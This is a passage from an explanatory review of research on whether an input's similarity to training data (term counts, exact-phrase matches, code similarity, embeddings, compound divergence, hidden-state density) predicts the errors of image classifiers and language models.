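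Neither method can replace a distance score for new inputs, because both need test examples with known correct answers to identify which training examples matter.

### What else changes when researchers delete data

The 2023 CLIP study measured similarity with one CLIP model and then retrained others. Different CLIP models probably represent the same images as similar, so the deletions may have targeted the examples that matter most for training CLIP models. Deleting similar images had a smaller effect when Mayilvahanan and colleagues pruned ImageNet with the same measure and trained an ordinary classifier, though the training data also differed. The encoder may also have missed some similar images, in which case the matched test understates their contribution. Nearest-neighbour similarities from a larger encoder had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 with the original ones, but that encoder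 was also a CLIP model.

Deleting similar examples also changes the training set's size and mix of data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReuScope*, separated these effects in image classifiers for capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a tiny camera. One collection, Kvasir-Capsule, supplied 72% of both the training and the validation images, and frames from the same videos appeared in both sets. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten classes.

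| Training images | All validation images | Validation images from other collections |
|---|---|---|
| All 37,607 | 82.5% | 74.5% |
| Random 10,596 | 77.9% | 69.5% |
| 10,591 after removing Kvasir-Capsule | 61.2% | 75.9% |

The smaller training set accounts for less than a quarter of the 21-point drop in accuracy on all validation images. Most of the drop comes from losing the collection that supplied most of the test images. On images from the other collections, accuracy rose slightly even though the training set had shrunk by 72%.

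Small changes in where the training images come from can also affect accuracy. In one reduced training set, Choi and colleagues replaced 66 pictures of ulcers from Kvasir-Capsule with 66 from another collection, keeping the number of images per class the same. Accuracy fell by 6.9 points on all validation images and rose by 9.8 points on those from other collections.

Choi and colleagues also compared near and far deletions while holding size, class and video fixed. They first deleted the 1,100 training frames that closely matched certain validation frames. They then deleted 876 more, either the frames next to those matches or frames farther away in the same video.

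Deleting the adjacent frames lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.36 percentage points more than deleting the distant ones, measured relative to validation frames without a close match. The deletions had no clear effect on accuracy, but accuracy was above 99.5% in every case, which left almost no room for a difference. Choi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory because they chose its design after seeing results. Repeating it on images that the model often gets wrong would be a stronger test of whether near neighbours prevent errors.

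## Similarity to the training text of language models

Large language models train on up to trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As with images, almost any new text would lie outside the convex hull of the training data, and a full nearest-neighbour search takes too much computation. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, estimated that searching only the Python files in one public collection for matches to one set of programming problems would take 520,000 processor hours, or about 59 years on one processor. Many developers also keep their training text secret. Researchers therefore use proxies that need less computation, such as counts of key terms, searches for exact phrases and distances in a model's hidden states.

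### Counting key terms

The simplest measure of similarity is how often a question's key terms occur in the training text. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) applied it to arithmetic, testing GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text. The model had to add or multiply a number below 100 and a number from 1 to 50. In a harder version, a "#" replaced the operation, and the model had to infer the operation from solved examples.

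They then subtracted accuracy on the least frequent tenth of the numbers from accuracy on the most frequent tenth. The table gives this gap in percentage points for prompts with 16 solved examples. For the last column, they ranked questions by how often the first number occurs within a few words of the correct answer.

| Task | Accuracy | Gap by count of the first number | Gap by count of the first number near the answer |
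|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 41% | 73 | 83 |
| Addition | 89% | 16 | 31 |
| Multiplication, hidden operation | 11% | 40 | 43 |
| Addition, hidden operation | 26% | 39 | 50 |

Even the rare numbers occurred millions of times in the training data, so missing data does not explain GPT-J-6B's lower accuracy on them. Difficulty may explain part of the gap, because small and round numbers such as 10 are probably common and also easy to multiply by. It is less likely to explain why multiplication accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24. The gap nearly vanished when the model converted decades to years, which only requires appending a zero. GPT-J-6B dates from 2021 and is tiny by current standards, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

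For factual questions, the best measure of support in the training text is the number of documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* counts documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions when about 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

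Counting the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer is a crude way to find relevant text. Of 300 documents that the researchers read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. Counting by the subject alone or the answer alone worked worse, and those counts didn't track accuracy among questions with fewer than five documents mentioning both. Questions with few relevant documents were not harder for people. On a second set of questions, people who could read the background text were most accurate on the ones with the fewest relevant documents.

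The retraining experiment in the same paper is evidence that these documents affect accuracy. But a user can't compute the count for a new question, because doing so requires knowing the answer.

Frequency can also mislead a model that uses it as a clue. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, a model with public training data, and tested it on comparisons such as which of two countries has the larger area. During the first 1,000 training steps, a frequency heuristic dominated its answers on at least seven of nine tasks. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another did poorly when the relative frequency of the two sentences pointed to the wrong answer. Common terms can therefore make an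 error more likely, and a distance score would not detect this.

### Searching for exact phrases

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that counts any exact sequence of tokens in a corpus. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a search can find the first and last by repeatedly halving the list, and their positions in the list give the count. With 5 trillion tokens, finding each end takes about 42 halvings. The index needs 7 bytes per token, or 35 terabytes at that size, but it can stay on disk. On one large corpus, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

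*Infini-gram mini* (2025) shrinks the index to 7% of the size of a standard one and uses it to look for contamination, meaning test questions that also appear in the training text.

Exact matching works well for finding copies but is a poor measure of distance. Almost every single word in a test set also appears in the training data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that each of three public corpora contains at least 99.9% of the words in four standard benchmarks. With long phrases, one changed word breaks the match. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) also finds phrases that differ by insertions, deletions or words with similar meanings.

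A match may also reflect wording more than knowledge. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model's answers to moral questions back to its training text. It cautions that some sources may match because they express reasoning in the same style as the answers, not because the model learned its moral knowledge from them.

An exact match with the training text also does not guarantee a better answer. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared questions about cause and effect built from sentences in the Pile with questions built from newer sentences. For models trained on the Pile, accuracy on the two sets differed by less than 1.5%. However, several of these models scored close to random guessing, so they had little ability for familiarity to improve.

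### Similar code

Two programs can do the same thing with different variable names, so Riddell and colleagues combined two kinds of similarity. They compared the reference solution to each test problem with successive passages of the training files, measuring how many characters would have to change to turn one into the other. They then compared the solution's syntax tree, which records its structure and ignores names and spacing, with those of the 500 closest matches. Their score is the higher of the two similarities, on a scale from 0 to 100.

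One reference solution checked whether all the numbers in a list are different. Its match in the training data checked a property of a graph, using code with the same structure but different names. The match scored 79 for character similarity and 93 for syntax similarity. Another match was nearly identical to the solution but mostly commented out, and it scored 91 for characters and 0 for syntax.

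The table shows accuracy on MBPP, a set of 500 short Python test problems, for the 10% of problems with the most similar training code and the 10% with the least similar code.

| Model | Training data | Most similar tenth | Least similar tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase, 15.5 billion parameters | The Stack | 72% | 22% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | The Pile | 40% | 8% |
| CodeGen-NL, 16 billion | The Pile | 48% | 6% |

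Simple programs are common, so the most similar tenth could be the easiest. Riddell and colleagues tested this by comparing models trained on different corpora. The Stack, a public collection of code used to train StarCoderBase, contained a perfect match for 104 of the 500 solutions. StarCoderBase solved 71% of those problems and 34% of the rest. The Pile, used to train CodeGen-NL, contained matches for only two of the 104. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104 problems, compared with 19.6% of all 500, so they were not easier for a model trained without most of their solutions. This is good evidence that similar code helped StarCoderBase, although the models also differ in other ways.

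The Stack had already been filtered to remove text that matched the test problems, but many similar solutions remained. The similarity score can also be wrong. For example, a program that counts the numbers at or below zero got a perfect syntax score against one that counts the numbers at or above zero. The search uses only one correct solution per problem, although most problems have several. StarCoderBase failed some problems even though its training data contained ten or more similar solutions, in one case probably because the problem description was harder than the code.

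Like the document count, this score can only be computed with the correct answer. It can help explain a benchmark result afterwards, but a programmer can't use it to decide whether to trust the model on a new problem.

### Embedding similarity

Embeddings let researchers compare texts by meaning, even when the texts share no words and the correct answers are unknown. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (2023) compared test sets with the Pile, the mostly English text used to train Pythia. It used word similarity, embedding similarity and perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. When the same task appeared in several languages, Pythia was more accurate in the languages more similar to its training data. Across different tasks in a standard benchmark, similarity did not explain accuracy.

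This makes sense if difficulty varies more between tasks than distance does. Translating a test keeps the task the same, whereas a logic puzzle in ordinary English can be harder than a trivia question full of unusual names.

*LMD3* (2024), which estimates the density of training text around a question, disputes such a definite conclusion. It argues that the right measure can explain a significant part of the variation in performance, but acknowledges that its results are not simple.

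### The same parts in new combinations

A question can combine familiar words in a way that does not appear in the training data. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposed a distance for such cases, compound divergence, which compares a whole training set with a whole test set.

Suppose the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set contains "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The two sets have the same parts (atoms) in different combinations (compounds). For each compound, let p be its share of all compounds in the training set and q its share in the test set:

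compound divergence = 1 − (p₁^0.1 × q₁^0.9 + p₂^0.1 × q₂^0.9 + …)

The divergence is 0 if the two sets have the same mix of compounds and 1 if they share none. Because the exponent on p is small, whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs. If a compound makes up half of the test set, its term is 0.5 when it also makes up half of the training set, 0.34 when it makes up 1%, and 0 when it is absent. Keysers and colleagues also computed a divergence for atoms, with both exponents at 0.5, and kept it at 0.02 or less so that unfamiliar atoms couldn't explain the errors.

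Keysers et al. (2020) generated 239,357 questions from a fixed set of rules, so they knew exactly which parts and combinations each question contained. They divided the questions into training and test sets in different ways and trained three types of network to translate the questions into database queries. The networks got 97–99% of test questions right when the division was random, but only 15–19% when the combinations in the two sets differed as much as the researchers could achieve, a divergence of about 0.7.

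Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy across the divisions of the data, while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11–22%. On a simpler dataset of navigation commands, accuracy stayed near 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2 and then fell to 1–6% at the maximum. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that the negative correlation between divergence and accuracy also holds for networks designed to handle new combinations.

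This is one of the strongest relations between distance and error, and the researchers controlled the distance. But it describes the average accuracy on a test set, not the risk of error on one question. Measuring the distance also requires the rules that generated the text, which nobody knows for ordinary writing. The models were small and trained from scratch in 2019, so their low accuracies don't show how a modern pretrained model would do.

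### Density of hidden states

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested whether density can identify poor summaries and translations. They trained a summarisation model on BBC articles and gave it articles from other publishers, Reddit stories and chat transcripts. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

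They averaged the network's last-layer activations over all tokens in each text, then fitted one Gaussian to the BBC examples and another to general web text. A text's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the BBC Gaussian minus its distance to the web Gaussian. A high score means the text looks more like general web text than like the BBC data.

People then rated 100 summaries from each of four sources. The table gives the Kendall rank correlation between each score and the ratings, with signs set so that higher is better.

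| Score | BBC only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Distance of the summary | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Perplexity and distances combined | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Distance barely correlated with quality within the BBC summaries. The correlation was higher across all four sources, probably largely because distance separated the sources and the model did worse on some than on others. For translation, distance correlated with quality less than perplexity did, even across all sources (0.20 against 0.29), but combining the two raised the correlation to 0.36. Distance and perplexity therefore seem to detect different failures, as distance and softmax confidence do for images.

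This study measures distance from the examples used to fine-tune the model for its task, not from the much larger text it was first trained on. For a general-purpose model, that larger text is usually secret, and the model may answer poorly even on subjects the text covers. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, therefore had models answer questions with known answers and fitted the Gaussian to the hidden states of the good answers. Their score measures how far a new answer lies from those good answers rather than from the training data.

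Scores based on a single average vector for each answer usually ranked answers no better than chance. *Rainproof* (2022) suggests this may be because the hidden states of text generators form several clusters, which one Gaussian fits badly. Measuring each token's distance and then averaging the distances worked much better, especially in the middle layers.

Vazhentsev and colleagues then trained a linear regression to combine the distances from all layers with the probability the language model gave its answer. The table shows how well the regression ranked the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

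| Questions | Answer's probability alone | Combination, trained on the same kind of question | Combination, trained on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Medical questions (MedQUAD) | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The combination is useful when users have labelled questions like the ones they will ask. On unfamiliar kinds of question, it did worse than the probability alone for two of the four sets. A second way of combining the signals, which relies more on the probability, did better on these questions.

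### Larger models and reasoning

Larger models need fewer examples to learn a fact, but they still depend on them. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how closely a simple linear calculation matches the way a network recalls a fact. This measure had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of times the subject and the answer occur together in the training text. Two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far fewer occurrences than one with 1 billion to reach a nearly perfect score, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

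Among the BLOOM models, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* extrapolated this trend and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer such questions well. That is more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM-176B has, assuming only size changes. Giving the model a relevant document to read reduced its dependence on the training text with far fewer resources.

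For code, the advantage of having seen a solution did not shrink with model size. The 7-billion-parameter StarCoderBase solved 64% of the MBPP problems whose solutions had a perfect match in its training data and 30% of the others. This gap was 33 points, compared with 37 for the 15.5-billion-parameter version.

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) measured how closely the probabilities of the Pythia models' answers follow the frequency of related phrases in their training text, the Pile. As the models grew, this dependence increased only for factual questions. In translation and mathematical reasoning, larger models produced more novel outputs and were more accurate. Reasoning may therefore depend less on similar text than recall does, but the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters.

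It is harder to test whether training a model specifically to reason weakens the relation further, because reasoning models also learn from the problems they practise on. A search of the original training text could find no similar problem even if the model had practised on hundreds. Riddell and colleagues left out models with extra training of this general kind because its effect is hard to measure alongside that of the original text. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) examines a version of the question, whether OpenAI's o1 still shows traces of its original training to predict the next word.

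### When the training text is secret

Researchers sometimes use a public corpus in place of a secret one. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* estimated document counts for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from a public collection of web pages. This substitution has some support, because document counts for trivia questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 across five public corpora, so a fact that is common in one is usually common in the others. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) explores the same substitution for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, though it is unknown how much their training data overlaps with the public corpus it uses.

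Searching a public corpus cannot establish whether a secret training corpus contains a specific document. The Stack contained perfect matches for 104 MBPP solutions and the Pile for 18, but only two solutions had matches in both, even though both corpora include large amounts of code from GitHub.

Another option is to test what the model already knows. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested leading models on problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, which ask contestants to work out the rules of unfamiliar languages. Most of the developers had not released their training data, so the paper used multiple-choice questions to check how much each model knew about the languages. Models that knew more tended to solve the problems better, with a correlation of 0.38. But a stronger model would probably do better on both tests even if its training text contained no more about these languages.

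Because users can't see a closed model's training text, they can't tell from a high benchmark score whether the model handled new problems or had seen similar ones. They also can't tell whether it got an obscure question wrong because it lacked similar training text. They can still measure a question's distance from a set of questions that the model is known to answer correctly, using an independent encoder if they can't access the model's hidden states.
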